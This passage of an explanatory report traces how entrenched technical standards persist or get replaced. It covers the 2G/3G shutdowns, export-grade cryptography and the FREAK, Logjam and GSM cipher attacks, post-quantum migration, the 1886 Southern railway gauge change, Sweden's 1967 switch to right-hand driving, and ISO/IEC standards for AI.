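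In richer countries, the main obstacle to closing 2G and 3G networks is usually equipment that people install and forget, such as lift alarms, burglar alarms, payment terminals and electricity meters. Phones are less of an obstacle because their owners replace them often. About seven million British smart meters need new communications units before 2G and 3G close. Since 2018, new car models in the EU have had to carry a device that calls the emergency services after a crash, and the original standard for it used a 2G or 3G voice call. European rules began to require 4G or 5G versions in new models only in 2026, and a car may stay on the road for 15 years or more.

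In 2024, hundreds of thousands of mobile customers in Australia had phones that made ordinary calls over 4G but switched to 3G for emergency calls, often without their owners knowing. Telstra, the largest operator, twice postponed its 3G closure, from June to August and then to October. The government then required operators to refuse service to any phone that could not reach the emergency number.

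## Cryptography export rules and the weak ciphers they left behind, 1976–2026

Some of 2G encryption's weakness was deliberate. Until about 2000, the United States and several European countries restricted exports of strong encryption, and companies complied by building weaker versions into their products and into shared standards. The restrictions on ordinary commercial products then largely ended, but the weak versions still worked on many web servers in 2015 and in new phones in 2018.

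### What a few bits of key are worth

A cipher is a procedure for scrambling a message with a key, a secret number that the recipient needs to unscramble it. Anyone who intercepts the message can try every possible key. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, about 1.1 trillion, and each added bit doubles that number. The figures in the table are for a machine that tries a billion keys a second, a rate that one modern graphics card can exceed for simple ciphers.

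| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 2.3 years |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 38 million years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 10²² years |

A thousand such machines would search the 56-bit keys in less than a day but would make no useful progress against 128 bits.

These figures apply to ciphers in which both sides already share a key. Public-key methods let two strangers agree on a key over an open line. They need much longer numbers, because mathematical shortcuts can break them faster than trying every key. The RSA method is secure only if nobody can find the two prime numbers that multiply to give the large number in its public key. Researchers first found these primes for a 512-bit key in 1999.

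### DES and the Munitions List

In 1973 the US National Bureau of Standards, now called NIST, asked for a cipher to protect unclassified government data. IBM submitted the only serious candidate. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and also protects American ones, reviewed the design. According to a declassified internal NSA history, the agency wanted a 48-bit key, IBM wanted 64 bits, and they compromised on 56. The government adopted the cipher in November 1976 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, the Stanford researchers who published the first public-key method that year, estimated that a $20 million machine could find a DES key in about a day.

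Also in 1976, Congress passed the Arms Export Control Act, which governs exports of items on the US Munitions List. The list included encryption alongside tanks and missiles, because codebreaking had been decisive in the Second World War and few people outside armies and embassies had used strong ciphers since. A company that wanted to sell encryption abroad needed a licence from the State Department, which relied on the NSA's advice. The NSA had an interest in the outcome because strong ciphers abroad would reduce what it could read.

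Officials and a software trade association negotiated the limits on key length, which no statute specified. In 1992, the government agreed to approve products quickly if they used either of two named ciphers with keys of no more than 40 bits. The usual limit for RSA keys was 512 bits. A few years later, engineers wrote these limits into the web's security protocol.

### Two editions of the same browser

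Netscape, whose browser dominated the early web, released an American version with 128-bit keys and an international one with 40-bit keys. Because Americans had to confirm where they lived before downloading the strong version, many of them used the weak one too.

Both editions had to work with the same websites, so Netscape's encryption protocol, the forerunner of TLS, began each connection with a negotiation in which the browser sent a list of the ciphers it supported and the server picked one. The list could include "export" ciphers. An American shop that wanted foreign customers had to accept them, and the first version of TLS, published in 1999, still included them.

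Export-grade encryption was already weak by the mid-1990s. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, recovered the key to an export-grade Netscape session in eight days, using idle time on about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 computers. As a compromise, Lotus gave foreign customers of its Notes software 64-bit keys but encrypted 24 of the bits so that only the NSA could read them, which left the agency 40 bits to search and everyone else 64.

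### How the limits ended

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with an 80-bit key. Each chip would have a unique number, split between two government agencies, and police with legal authority could obtain both halves and listen to calls. Use was voluntary, but the government hoped its own purchases would make Clipper a de facto standard.

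Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories found a flaw in the Clipper chip in 1994. Each chip sent a block of data that identified it to the police, and the receiving chip checked this block with only a 16-bit checksum. A user could try random blocks until one passed, which took about 65,000 attempts on average, and then make calls that the police could not decrypt. Civil liberties groups opposed the whole idea, and foreign customers had no reason to buy a phone that the American government could tap. Few people bought one, so the government could easily abandon the chip, and it did within about three years.

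The export limits also faced a legal challenge. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper about it. The State Department told him he needed an arms exporter's licence, and he sued in 1995 with the support of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code was speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on it. An appeals panel agreed by two votes to one in May 1999. The full court then withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government changed its rules before the rehearing, so the case never produced a binding appellate ruling.

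In 1996 a committee of the National Research Council concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. That November President Clinton ordered commercial encryption moved from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's export controls. At first the Commerce Department allowed 56-bit exports only from companies that promised to add a way for the authorities to recover keys. It dropped that condition in 1998. In July of that year the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit DES key in 56 hours.

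In January 2000 the government allowed companies to export retail products with keys of any length after a single review, except to a few embargoed countries. The lawsuit's contribution is hard to judge because software companies were also losing sales to foreign competitors and had growing support in Congress, and the DES machine had made a 56-bit limit difficult to defend.

### FREAK and Logjam

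TLS 1.1, published in 2006, formally dropped the export options. Mainstream browsers stopped offering them, and server operators assumed any remaining server support was harmless because a modern browser and a modern server would always agree on something stronger. Two attacks announced in 2015 proved them wrong. In both, the attacker had to sit between browser and server, for instance by controlling a Wi-Fi network, and alter their negotiation.

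*A Messy State of the Union*, by Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues, describes FREAK, an attack they discovered and later disclosed in March 2015. The attacker changed the browser's request to ask for export-grade RSA, and the server replied with a 512-bit key. Bugs in several widely used programs made browsers accept the short key even though they had asked for normal RSA. The attacker could then break the key and read or change the traffic. Many servers reused one such key until they restarted, so a few hours of computing could allow days of eavesdropping. The vulnerable browsers included Safari, Internet Explorer and Chrome on Android.

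The University of Michigan (2015) scanned the internet every day and found that 26.3 percent of HTTPS servers still accepted export RSA on 3 March, as did 36.7 percent of those with certificates that browsers trust. By about 10 March, the share among servers with trusted certificates had fallen to 6.5 percent, but among the million most popular sites it had fallen only from 9.6 to 8.5 percent. A likely reason for the difference is that a few large hosting companies fixed many servers at once.

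*The New South Wales iVote System* (2015) describes an Australian state election in which online voting opened less than two weeks after the announcement. An outside analytics service that supplied code to the voting site still accepted export RSA. Breaking a 512-bit key took about seven hours on rented computers and cost about $100.

Logjam, announced in May, attacked Diffie-Hellman, the 1976 public-key method in which two sides do arithmetic with a large prime number that both know. TLS servers signed the prime they sent but not the name of the cipher they had chosen, so a browser could not tell that an attacker had switched the server to its export option. The fault was in the protocol itself, and browsers could prevent the attack only by refusing short primes.

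In *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues found that 8.4 percent of the HTTPS sites among the million most popular accepted export-grade Diffie-Hellman. For all servers with trusted certificates, the paper gives 3.4 percent in one place and 4.9 percent in another. Most of the work of breaking Diffie-Hellman depends only on the prime, and 92 percent of the vulnerable popular sites used one of two primes. After a week of computing for each prime, the researchers could take about a minute to break any connection that used it.

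The more common prime came from Apache, a widely used web server program. Apache's developers added it in 2005, five years after the export rules relaxed, and it stayed until a later version disabled the export options. About 564,000 servers with trusted certificates still used it in 2015.

The same economy of scale applies to stronger settings. Millions of servers shared a few standard 1,024-bit primes, some of them published in 1998. Adrian and colleagues estimated that an intelligence agency could plausibly afford the preparatory computing for one, which would let it read traffic to 18 percent of popular HTTPS sites. Doing the same for a second prime would expose 66 percent of one common type of private network connection. Sharing primes made the software simpler to write, but it also let an attacker reuse one computation against everyone who relied on the same prime.

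### The weak ciphers in phones

In the late 1980s, GSM's designers specified two ciphers for calls, A5/1 and a deliberately weaker one, A5/2. *A brief history on the withdrawal of the A5/2 ciphering algorithm* (2010) explains that western European countries were to use A5/1, while manufacturers sold equipment with only A5/2 to the eastern bloc. But GSMA's *A5/2 withdrawal from handsets* (2004) states that most GSM operators in the world used A5/2, "for export control reasons". Both ciphers use a 64-bit key, but Leurent's *Cryptanalysis of GEA-1 and GEA-2* (2022) lists an attack on A5/2 that takes only about 2¹⁶ (65,536) steps.

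Outsiders reverse-engineered A5/2 in 1999 and broke it almost immediately. The industry began to act only after August 2003, when three Israeli researchers showed that A5/2 also endangered calls that used A5/1. A phone generated the same key for both ciphers, so an attacker could record a call encrypted with A5/1, later trick the phone into using A5/2, recover the key and decrypt the recording. The only fix was to remove A5/2 from every phone.

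GSMA proposed removing A5/2 from phones by the end of 2005 and expected this to be a minor software change. Osmocom's *Withdrawal of A5/2 algorithim support*, a timeline compiled from the minutes of standards meetings, shows why it took until 2007. Some manufacturers would not remove A5/2 while operators, mainly in North America, were still using it. New phones without A5/2 would have no encryption on networks that supported only that cipher. GSMA replied that this was preferable, since A5/2 gave no more protection than an unencrypted call. In July 2007 3GPP's security group approved a ban on A5/2 in phones, eight years after the cipher was first broken.

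GEA-1 encrypted traffic on GPRS, the data service that operators added to GSM around 2000. It has a 64-bit key, and its designers kept the algorithm secret. Beierle, Derbez and colleagues obtained the design from an anonymous source and analysed it in *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2* (2021). The cipher keeps its working data in three registers of 31, 32 and 33 bits, which it fills from the key at the start. The 31-bit and 33-bit registers together have about 2⁶⁴ possible starting states, but the way GEA-1 fills them limits them to 2⁴⁰. An attacker can search those states separately from the third register, so the cipher provides only 40 bits of security.

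To test whether the weakness could be accidental, the researchers changed the feedback rules of two registers at random a million times. None of the resulting ciphers was nearly as weak as GEA-1. The 1998 design report also required a cipher that was "generally exportable", and a French decree of that year exempted ciphers from some controls if all their keys could be tried in 2⁴⁰ attempts. Amzaleg and Dinur also describe the weakness as presumably intentional in *Refined Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Ciphers GEA-1 and GEA-2*. ETSI later acknowledged that export rules had limited the cipher's strength.

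ETSI banned GEA-1 from new phones in 2013. Beierle and colleagues tested six models released between 2016 and 2018, including an iPhone, a Samsung Galaxy and a Huawei, and all six still supported it. A survey of 100 operators found none that used GEA-1, but an attacker with a fake base station could still use a phone's support for it to recover the key from an earlier session that had used a stronger cipher. The ban had little effect partly because nobody checked whether phones complied. The industry's certification scheme added a test in January 2021, after the researchers reported their findings. The researchers also asked ETSI to drop GEA-2, a successor that lacks the hidden flaw but is still below full strength, and Ruhr University Bochum (2021) reports that ETSI agreed.

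### Why nobody removed them

An operator who removed an old cipher risked complaints from anyone whose equipment supported nothing else, while keeping it caused no problems that the operator could see. The export limits were temporary, but complying with them had added an optional feature to thousands of products, and repealing them gave nobody a reason to remove it. Beurdouche and colleagues call the result in TLS "legacy bloat".

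This differs from the lock-in that Arthur modelled, because website owners did not need to wait for one another and hardly any of them preferred export keys. An engineer who worked on Logjam told Threatpost that changing the ciphers was "not difficult", and by then only about 1 percent of servers still accepted export-grade Diffie-Hellman. Website owners had lacked a public demonstration of harm. The phone ciphers were harder to remove, because operators and manufacturers did have to wait for each other.

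Bhargavan, who worked on both FREAK and Logjam, said, "Obsolete crypto can bite you decades later". Downgrade attacks also harm people who made no mistake. A browser with excellent ciphers was only as safe as the weakest option an attacker could make it accept.

### Replacing DES, and designing for replacement

The usual remedy is cryptographic agility, which means designing systems so that operators can replace a cipher without replacing everything around it. GSM had little of it. Its engineers specified a stronger cipher, A5/3, in 2002, but GSMA found virtually no support for it five years later. 3GPP's security group did not discuss requiring network equipment to accept new ciphers through software alone until 2009.

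TLS let browsers and servers choose among many ciphers, and the FREAK and Logjam attacks exploited that flexibility. A system that can add ciphers also needs a way to retire them. TLS 1.3 therefore offers far fewer options and makes the server sign the whole negotiation, including the choice of cipher, so a browser can detect tampering.

DES shows that a standard can take a long time to retire even when a good replacement is available. In 1997 NIST announced a competition for its successor, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). The secrecy around DES had led people to suspect that the NSA had hidden a weakness in it, so NIST published every entry and invited anyone, including the entrants, to attack them. Fifteen designs from a dozen countries qualified, which NIST cut to five in 1999. In October 2000 it chose Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, and in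 2001 made it a federal standard with keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits.

AES was free to use and faster in software than triple DES, the stopgap of running DES three times with different keys. A company could therefore gain by switching even if others did not. NIST withdrew DES itself in 2005. But banks and payment terminals relied heavily on triple DES, and NIST allowed its use for encrypting new data until the end of 2023, 25 years after a machine broke DES.

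### Quantum-resistant cryptography

A large enough quantum computer could break RSA, Diffie-Hellman and the newer elliptic-curve methods that most websites use. AES with long keys would remain secure. No such computer exists yet, but someone could record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later, so information that must stay secret for decades needs protection early.

NIST used the AES model again in 2016, opening a competition that drew dozens of entries. In August 2024 it published three standards. ML-KEM lets two sides agree on a key, while ML-DSA and SLH-DSA are for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. Public scrutiny eliminated some promising candidates, including SIKE, which had survived several rounds before researchers broke it in 2022 in about an hour on an ordinary computer.

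Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's researchers used the AI model Claude Mythos Preview to significantly weaken HAWK, which was a candidate in NIST's continuing search for additional signature methods. They also improved the attacks on versions of AES with fewer rounds of scrambling than the real cipher. Neither result affects systems in use. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) describes the HAWK attack as very easy to verify, since anyone can run it against a weaker version of the scheme in a few hours. Such results strengthen the case for keeping every cipher replaceable, including the new ones.

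*Mind the Gap* (Wickramasinghe, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists the dates governments have set for the change and each government's view of hybrids, which combine an old method with a new one so that an attacker has to break both.

| Jurisdiction | Complete the move by | Force of the guidance | View of hybrids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 2030 | Mandatory for government and critical systems | Allowed but not recommended |
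| France and Germany | 2030 | Advisory | Recommended |
| Canada | 2031 | Advisory | Not stated |
| United Kingdom | 2035 | Advisory | A transitional step |
| United States | 2035 | Mandatory for government and critical systems | Allowed but not recommended |

The researchers also tested a million popular websites from 11 locations worldwide. About 684,000 of them completed a TLS 1.3 connection in every round of testing. Among these, the share that used quantum-resistant key agreement by default rose from 31 percent in July 2025 to 47 percent in November and 49 percent in March 2026. The share among all websites is probably lower, since this group excludes those that do not support TLS 1.3. Adoption has still been fast compared with that of TLS 1.2, which took nearly five years to reach 15 percent.

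Every site that had switched used the same hybrid by default, which combines an elliptic-curve method with the middle-strength version of ML-KEM. This hybrid has become a de facto standard, although American and Australian guidance favors the highest strength and does not recommend hybrids. Hosting or delivery companies managed the encryption for about 94 percent of the sites using it, and two such companies, Cloudflare and Fastly, accounted for nearly 70 percent. Fewer than one in ten of the sites that appeared to manage their own encryption had switched.

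Official deadlines made no visible difference to adoption. It averaged 32 percent in countries with targets of 2030 or 2031 and 46 percent in those with later targets, mainly because the two groups differed in how many sites used the big providers. Among sites hosted by Cloudflare, adoption was about 94 percent in both groups. In Canada, Germany and India, fewer than 7 percent of government sites had switched.

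The change was easy for the providers because TLS already had a negotiation step where it could be added, and browsers had begun offering the hybrid. The hybrid adds about 1,100 bytes in each direction and no measurable delay. Some servers and middleboxes failed when Chrome introduced it in 2024, because the browser's opening message no longer fitted in one packet, but Wickramasinghe and colleagues found very few such errors.

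However, sites are accumulating old ciphers again. Among sites managed by large providers, 74 percent of those with quantum-resistant key agreement also accepted at least one obsolete cipher, compared with 50 percent of those without it. Providers keep these ciphers so that old devices can connect.

None of the sites used quantum-resistant signatures. Replacing signatures is less urgent, because a future quantum computer cannot impersonate a website in a past conversation. Quantum-resistant signatures are also larger. A typical ML-DSA signature takes up about 3,300 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve one, and each connection needs several. But as long as browsers accept the old signatures, an attacker with a quantum computer could impersonate any website, including one that has switched to quantum-resistant signatures.

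## Standards that were replaced, and how the histories compare

Standards such as the QWERTY keyboard and the 32-bit address attract study because they lasted. Few people have heard of 133⅓ Hz electricity or the ARPANET's first protocol, because engineers replaced them. Anyone who looks only at survivors will overestimate how often an early choice becomes permanent. Ten famous survivors might come from twelve early standards or from a thousand, and the survivors alone are not enough to tell which. Electrical grids, the internet, mobile phones and cryptography are also familiar examples because some of their standards lasted, although people abandoned others in each field.

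Standards that people replaced even though they were already widely used are a useful check on the idea that early standards become permanent. Two well-documented examples are the railway gauge of the American South and the side of the road Swedes drove on.

### The railway gauge of the American South

A railway's gauge is the distance between its two rails. The most common gauge, 4 feet 8½ inches, comes from horse-drawn coal tramways near Newcastle in northern England, where the engineer George Stephenson gained his early experience. Puffert recounts that Stephenson kept this gauge for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830 and became the model for many others. A team competing for the contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. Engineers have usually preferred wider gauges, but over half of the world's railway routes use Stephenson's.

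American railway companies built their first lines to serve a single city or region, and each left the gauge to its chief engineer. According to Linda Hall Library's *The Transcontinental Railroad*, the Charleston & Hamburg line in the South used a 5-foot gauge, and nearby states copied it so that their railways could connect. Puffert found in *The Standardization of Track Gauge on North American Railways, 1830–1890* (2000) that North America had nine regions with different common gauges by the 1860s. As long-distance traffic grew, most of these regions converted to Stephenson's gauge. By the early 1880s the South was the only large region that still used a different one.

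*Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility* (Gross, 2019) describes the problems caused by differing railway gauges. In the 1850s a change of gauge delayed freight by a day while workers moved it from one train to another. By the 1870s many railways used a gateway technology, a steam hoist that lifted each car so workers could swap the wheeled frame underneath. This took only a few minutes per car, but the railways needed yards full of spare frames, and cars on mismatched frames had to travel slowly and could tip over on curves.

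No railway could solve the problem alone. A line on the edge of the South that converted by itself would only have moved the break in gauge to its other end, and a line in the interior would have cut itself off from its neighbours. A price-fixing cartel, the Southern Railway & Steamship Association, got them to move together. Founded in 1875, it included nearly all the region's major carriers and cut off connecting traffic to railways that refused to join. Two lines to the Midwest had converted in 1881 and 1885, which put pressure on their competitors. The cartel's members agreed in July 1885 to follow, and in February 1886 they set the conversion for 31 May and 1 June. They chose 4 feet 9 inches, which was close enough to Stephenson's gauge for trains to run on both.

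In the weeks before the change, the railways loosened track and altered some of their cars and locomotives. Scientific American Supplement's *The Change Of Gauge Of Southern Railroads In 1886 Part 3*, a first-hand account, describes a rehearsal on about 200 miles of line a week early. Men from other divisions watched and helped. A crew of 24 to 26 handled each section of about eight miles. Six pulled spikes, four shifted the rail, twelve drove new spikes, and two pushed the cars and carried water. Some companies offered prizes for finishing first, and found that crews competing for them put back too few spikes.

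Work began at about 3:30 in the morning. Over 36 hours, crews moved one rail three inches inward along 13,000 miles of track. Freight stopped for about three days.

Gross estimates the total cost at $1.2 million or more, equivalent to about $31 million in 2019. The cost was low because workers could adjust equipment instead of replacing it. Scientific American Supplement's *The Change Of Gauge Of Southern Railroads In 1886 Part 5* gives one company's average costs as $76 for a locomotive and its tender, $4 for a freight car and $44 for a mile of track. Another railway spent about 1.6 times its direct costs from breaks in gauge the year before, so it could expect to recover the money within two years.

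The cartel kept the savings from the conversion. On the shortest routes Gross studied, rail freight rose by about 50 percent and steamship freight fell by about 30 percent, but total shipments did not grow and freight rates did not fall. Gross argues that the cartel made the conversion possible by giving the railways a place to agree and letting them recoup the cost, and that without it or a wave of mergers, the change might not have happened when it did or on that scale. But other regions had converted earlier without this cartel, so the cartel probably affected when the railways converted more than whether they eventually did.

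The South gave up a gauge that many engineers would have preferred and joined a larger installed base. Puffert finds that wherever railways have resolved differences in gauge, they have settled on one of the earliest gauges. Conversion has become too expensive in some places. Spain kept its own gauge after the cost of changing it was estimated at $5 billion.

### Sweden changes sides

Swedes drove on the left until 1967, while their neighbours in Norway and Finland drove on the right. Baldwin's *Sweden Changes to Right-Hand Driving* puts the first parliamentary bill to change sides about 40 years earlier. In a 1955 referendum, 83 percent of voters chose to stay on the left. But 1.5 million vehicles crossed the border that year, officials expected at least 15 million by 1970, and accidents between drivers used to different sides were rising faster than traffic. A government inquiry that began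 in 1960 recommended the change, according to the Washington Examiner's *Remembering the Day Sweden Moved to the Right*. Parliament approved it in May 1963 by almost six to one.

The delay was expensive. Officials estimated the cost at 16 million kronor for a change in 1943, 27 million in 1946 and 215 million in 1959. Pocket puts the final bill at 628 million. Inflation may explain part of the increase, since Baldwin does not say whether the earlier figures allow for it, but Sweden also had far more vehicles, signs and junctions to change by 1967.

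A commission of six people ran the project, with two advisory groups of ten. Slightly more than half of the money went to vehicles, mostly buses, whose doors were on the wrong side. Operators had four years' notice, which kept this cost down. They bought 4,020 new buses but retired only about 1,000 old ones a year or more early. Most Swedish cars already had the steering wheel on the left, so their owners had to pay only for new headlamps. A special vehicle tax covered almost all the other costs.

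Crews installed signs for the right-hand side in advance and covered many of them. They painted the new road markings in white beside the old yellow ones, and drivers followed the yellow until the day of the change. Planners decided against letting drivers practise beforehand. In simulator tests, people who drove on the right and then went back to the left made more mistakes than people who had never switched.

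At 5 a.m. on Sunday 3 September 1967, traffic in Sweden switched from the left side of the road to the right. Most of the country had stopped driving for five hours, and Stockholm for 28. Over the next two months, fatal accidents were well below what was usual for the season, probably partly because of lower speed limits, and total accidents were about average. The average driver drifted back to the left at least once. Nearly two months after the change, 57 percent of Swedes approved of it and 20 percent opposed it.

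When Sweden switched to driving on the right in 1967, the authorities also brought road signs into line with the rest of the continent, changed the right-of-way rule and rebuilt awkward junctions. The ARPANET's managers passed up a similar opportunity in 1983, when they moved the network to TCP/IP but left the protocol's addresses at 32 bits.

Baldwin lists the European countries that still drove on the left after Sweden switched to the right: Great Britain, Ireland, Cyprus, Malta and Iceland. All are islands without a land border to a country that drives on the right. Iceland switched the following year, partly to match Sweden, but the others still drive on the left. This suggests that countries change a standard when incompatibility with their neighbours causes enough problems, and that a standard can otherwise last indefinitely.

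### The four technologies compared

| Technology | Deciding choice | Who made it | Alternatives | What raised the switching cost | What reopened the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical grids | 50 and 60 Hz, about 1890–91 | Engineers at a few manufacturers | 25, 40 and 133⅓ Hz | Customers' motors and clocks | Conversion programmes by utilities and governments |
| Internet | 32-bit address, 1977–78 | Vint Cerf at ARPA | 128-bit or variable-length addresses | Equipment that understood only the old format | Shortage of addresses |
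| Mobile phones | GSM's narrowband radio design, 1987 | State-owned operators and four governments | Alcatel's wideband design | Networks and customers' phones | A new generation every ten years |
| Cryptography | 40-bit limit on export keys, 1992 | US officials and a software trade association | Full-strength keys | Fear of cutting off old devices | Looser rules in 2000, public attacks in 2015 |

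Small groups made most of these choices and rarely expected them to last. Cerf thought 32 bits was enough for an experiment, and Westinghouse's engineers were matching generators to the steam engines of their day. GSM's designers, by contrast, knew they were choosing a system for much of a continent, and they spent five years on it.

Conditions attached to money or permission had more effect than formal adoption alone. The US National Science Foundation required its network to use TCP/IP, and European law reserved frequencies for a common digital system. In contrast, OSI lost to TCP/IP despite approval from ISO and many governments, and the IEC's world plug has not been widely adopted. Bundling also mattered, as users received TCP/IP with their Unix workstations and export-grade ciphers with their browsers.

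The fastest way to replace an entrenched standard has been for an authority to set a date it could enforce, as the ARPANET's managers, the Southern railway cartel and the Swedish government did. Dates have much less effect when an authority cannot enforce them. The American requirement that federal agencies buy OSI computers after August 1990 did not save OSI, and official deadlines have not visibly changed how quickly websites adopt quantum-resistant encryption.

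New generations of equipment can also replace a standard without anyone ordering a change, as happened with mobile phones and with American electric power, where 60 Hz replaced 25 Hz.

Gateways have had mixed effects. The rotary converter helped alternating current spread, but it also reduced the pressure to abandon the old system, as address translation and Japan's converter stations did.

The last route is for a dominant firm to change its products' default behavior, as Google did with QUIC and Cloudflare did with quantum-resistant key agreement. This can be as fast as a government order, but it works only for products the firm controls.

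Several cases do not fit these patterns. The American mobile market never settled on one second-generation standard, and Berlin's electricity company doubled its voltage without waiting for anyone else. Export-grade ciphers survived on websites that could have easily removed them, so high switching costs are not the only reason old standards persist.

### Lessons that others have drawn for AI

Two groups have studied other industries for guidance on AI standards. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) reports on workshops held between July and October 2022 by the Center for a New American Security and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), both American think tanks. Participants examined banking, workplace safety, cybersecurity, green buildings and medical devices.

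Between 1981 and 2010, the US workplace safety regulator took more than seven years on average to issue a standard. The private non-profit that runs the main green building standard in North America can update it much faster.

American regulators can approve some medical devices without full testing if the devices closely resemble an existing product. After many small changes, a device may be quite different from the one regulators originally examined. Developers modify AI models step by step too, so Narayanan and colleagues recommend that government agencies work out which changes to an AI system require new tests. They also recommend an AI equivalent of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that publicly lists countries with weak controls on money laundering. Of the 98 countries it had listed, 72 had made reforms and come off the lists. This is encouraging, but some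 might have reformed anyway.

The organisers chose sectors "where standards are well-established", so the selection problem arises here too. Workshops on such sectors can show how a working system operates, but not that its features caused its success, because sectors where standards failed may have had the same features.

The second study, *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), comes from a Montreal research centre, with funding from Google's philanthropic arm. It covers nanotechnology, European environmental data, telecommunications since the telegraph, and the internet. Its most useful case for AI safety is nanotechnology. In 2011 the European Commission defined a nanomaterial as one in which at least half of the particles measure between 1 and 100 nanometres. Laboratories had no validated way to measure this, so they classified identical materials differently.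 A project with 29 partners then assessed more than 40 measurement techniques and wrote 23 standard procedures. A definition of a dangerous AI capability would have the same weakness if developers had no agreed test for it.

Faveri and colleagues recommend agreeing on definitions and measurements early, within frameworks that can adapt, and they warn that there may be little time left to do this for AI. They criticise a 2007 European directive on environmental data because its rigid specifications did not suit later technology, and the Netherlands had to build costly software to connect its air quality monitors. The two recommendations are in tension, since an early definition may be wrong. The Commission revised its nanomaterial definition in 2022, and the project's tools accommodated the change, which suggests that an early standard does less harm if people can revise it easily.

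The study says that joining incompatible systems takes "exponentially more effort" once they are established, but it does not measure this. Testing the claim would require knowing how much it cost to change the same standard at different dates. Sweden's four estimates come closest, but they cover only one country and may not be adjusted for inflation.

Faveri and colleagues acknowledge that their cases are mainly European and North American and that other researchers might interpret them differently. Their internet case is one example. They credit TCP/IP's victory partly to the US government's clear preference for it, but the government also ordered its agencies to buy OSI products.

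### How much a few cases can show

Sweden and the American South each changed a standard with a large installed base within days. Either case is enough to disprove the claim that such standards never change. Cases can also show how a process works, for instance why no Southern railway wanted to convert first.

A handful of cases is weak evidence of how often a pattern occurs. Suppose four standards picked at random all showed the same pattern. If the pattern held for only 47 percent of standards, this would still happen about one time in twenty (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05), so the true share could plausibly be below half. The actual cases are weaker evidence than that, because nobody picked them at random and they overlap. Web encryption is part of the history of both the internet and cryptography, and telecommunications companies shaped both OSI and GSM.

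Most of these standards also exist to make equipment work together, and users follow them because incompatibility harms them directly. An AI safety standard mainly restricts what a developer may do, and a developer that ignores it can still sell a working product. Workplace safety and medical device standards are closer to AI safety standards in this respect, and companies comply with them largely because a regulator can punish them. Network effects may therefore do less to keep an AI safety standard in place than they did for railway gauges or internet addresses.

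## Formal standards bodies and AI, 2017–2026

In *Standards for AI Governance* (2019), Peter Cihon, then a research affiliate at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, distinguished network standards from enforced standards. Companies adopt network standards, such as Wi-Fi, because they all gain from a common choice. Enforced standards, such as limits on pollution, are harder to establish because any one company would gain by ignoring them. Most ISO and IEC standards are network standards. Cihon expected an enforced standard for safety in basic AI research to be especially hard to get, because research is so far from any sale that customers have little reason to demand one.

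### How a formal standard is made

ISO and IEC are private organisations with one national body per country, such as the British Standards Institution (BSI). A national body proposes a new standard, and if enough others agree to work on it, a committee passes the job to a working group. National bodies appoint the group's experts, many of whom work for companies with an interest in the result. The group redrafts until it reaches consensus, meaning that no important party maintains its objection, even if not everyone agrees. The committee comments on the draft, and then each national body casts one vote. At ISO a draft passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes go against it.

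The whole process usually takes about three years, and committees typically revise a standard every five years. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), a policy brief, describes this as too slow for AI. It also notes that ISO and IEC committees work only on what their members propose, and that most of their standards are behind a paywall. OSI's designers followed much the same procedure in the 1980s.

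### How a voluntary standard gains force

ISO standards are voluntary until a government, customer or insurer requires them. Governments can write a standard into law or require it of their suppliers, and World Trade Organization rules push them to base their technical regulations on international standards where these exist. Insurers can have a similar effect. In the 1890s, American fire insurers backed Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical goods, and shops and builders came to look for its approval.

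A company can also pay an independent auditor to certify that it meets a standard. Cihon's example is ISO 14001, an environmental management standard. By 2017 it had over 360,000 certifications in 171 countries, although certifying a single facility could cost more than $100,000. Companies paid because a certificate improved their reputation with regulators. Cihon noted that ISO 14001 had spread good practice without solving the larger environmental problems, and expected AI standards to have similar limits.

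### The ISO/IEC committee and ISO/IEC 42001

ISO and IEC set up a joint subcommittee on AI, known as SC 42, in late 2017. It first met in Beijing in April 2018. The American national body ran its secretariat, and its first chair worked for Huawei. Its early standards defined terms, described ways to assess the robustness of neural networks and gave guidance on managing risk. They covered AI in general, not frontier models.

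ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, was the committee's first standard that organisations could be certified against. It sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to control its work.

1. Decide which of its AI activities the system covers, adopt an AI policy and make named people responsible for it.
2. Assess the risks of those activities, and separately assess how its AI systems could affect individuals and society.
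3. Choose controls to deal with the risks, compare them with the 38 in the standard's annex and justify any that it leaves out.
4. Monitor the results, audit itself, have senior managers review the system and correct what has gone wrong.

An outside auditor first reads the documents, then visits and uses interviews and records to check that staff do what the documents describe. A certificate lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.

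The auditor does not test the AI models. The standard sets no limit on what a model may do and does not list dangerous capabilities to look for, so a company that accepts a high level of risk and properly documents its reasons can still pass. This generality lets the same text apply to a hospital and a frontier developer, and keeps it from going out of date with each new model. Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business both obtained certificates within about a year of the standard's publication. A customer can learn from the certificates that the companies have procedures, but very little about how their models behave.

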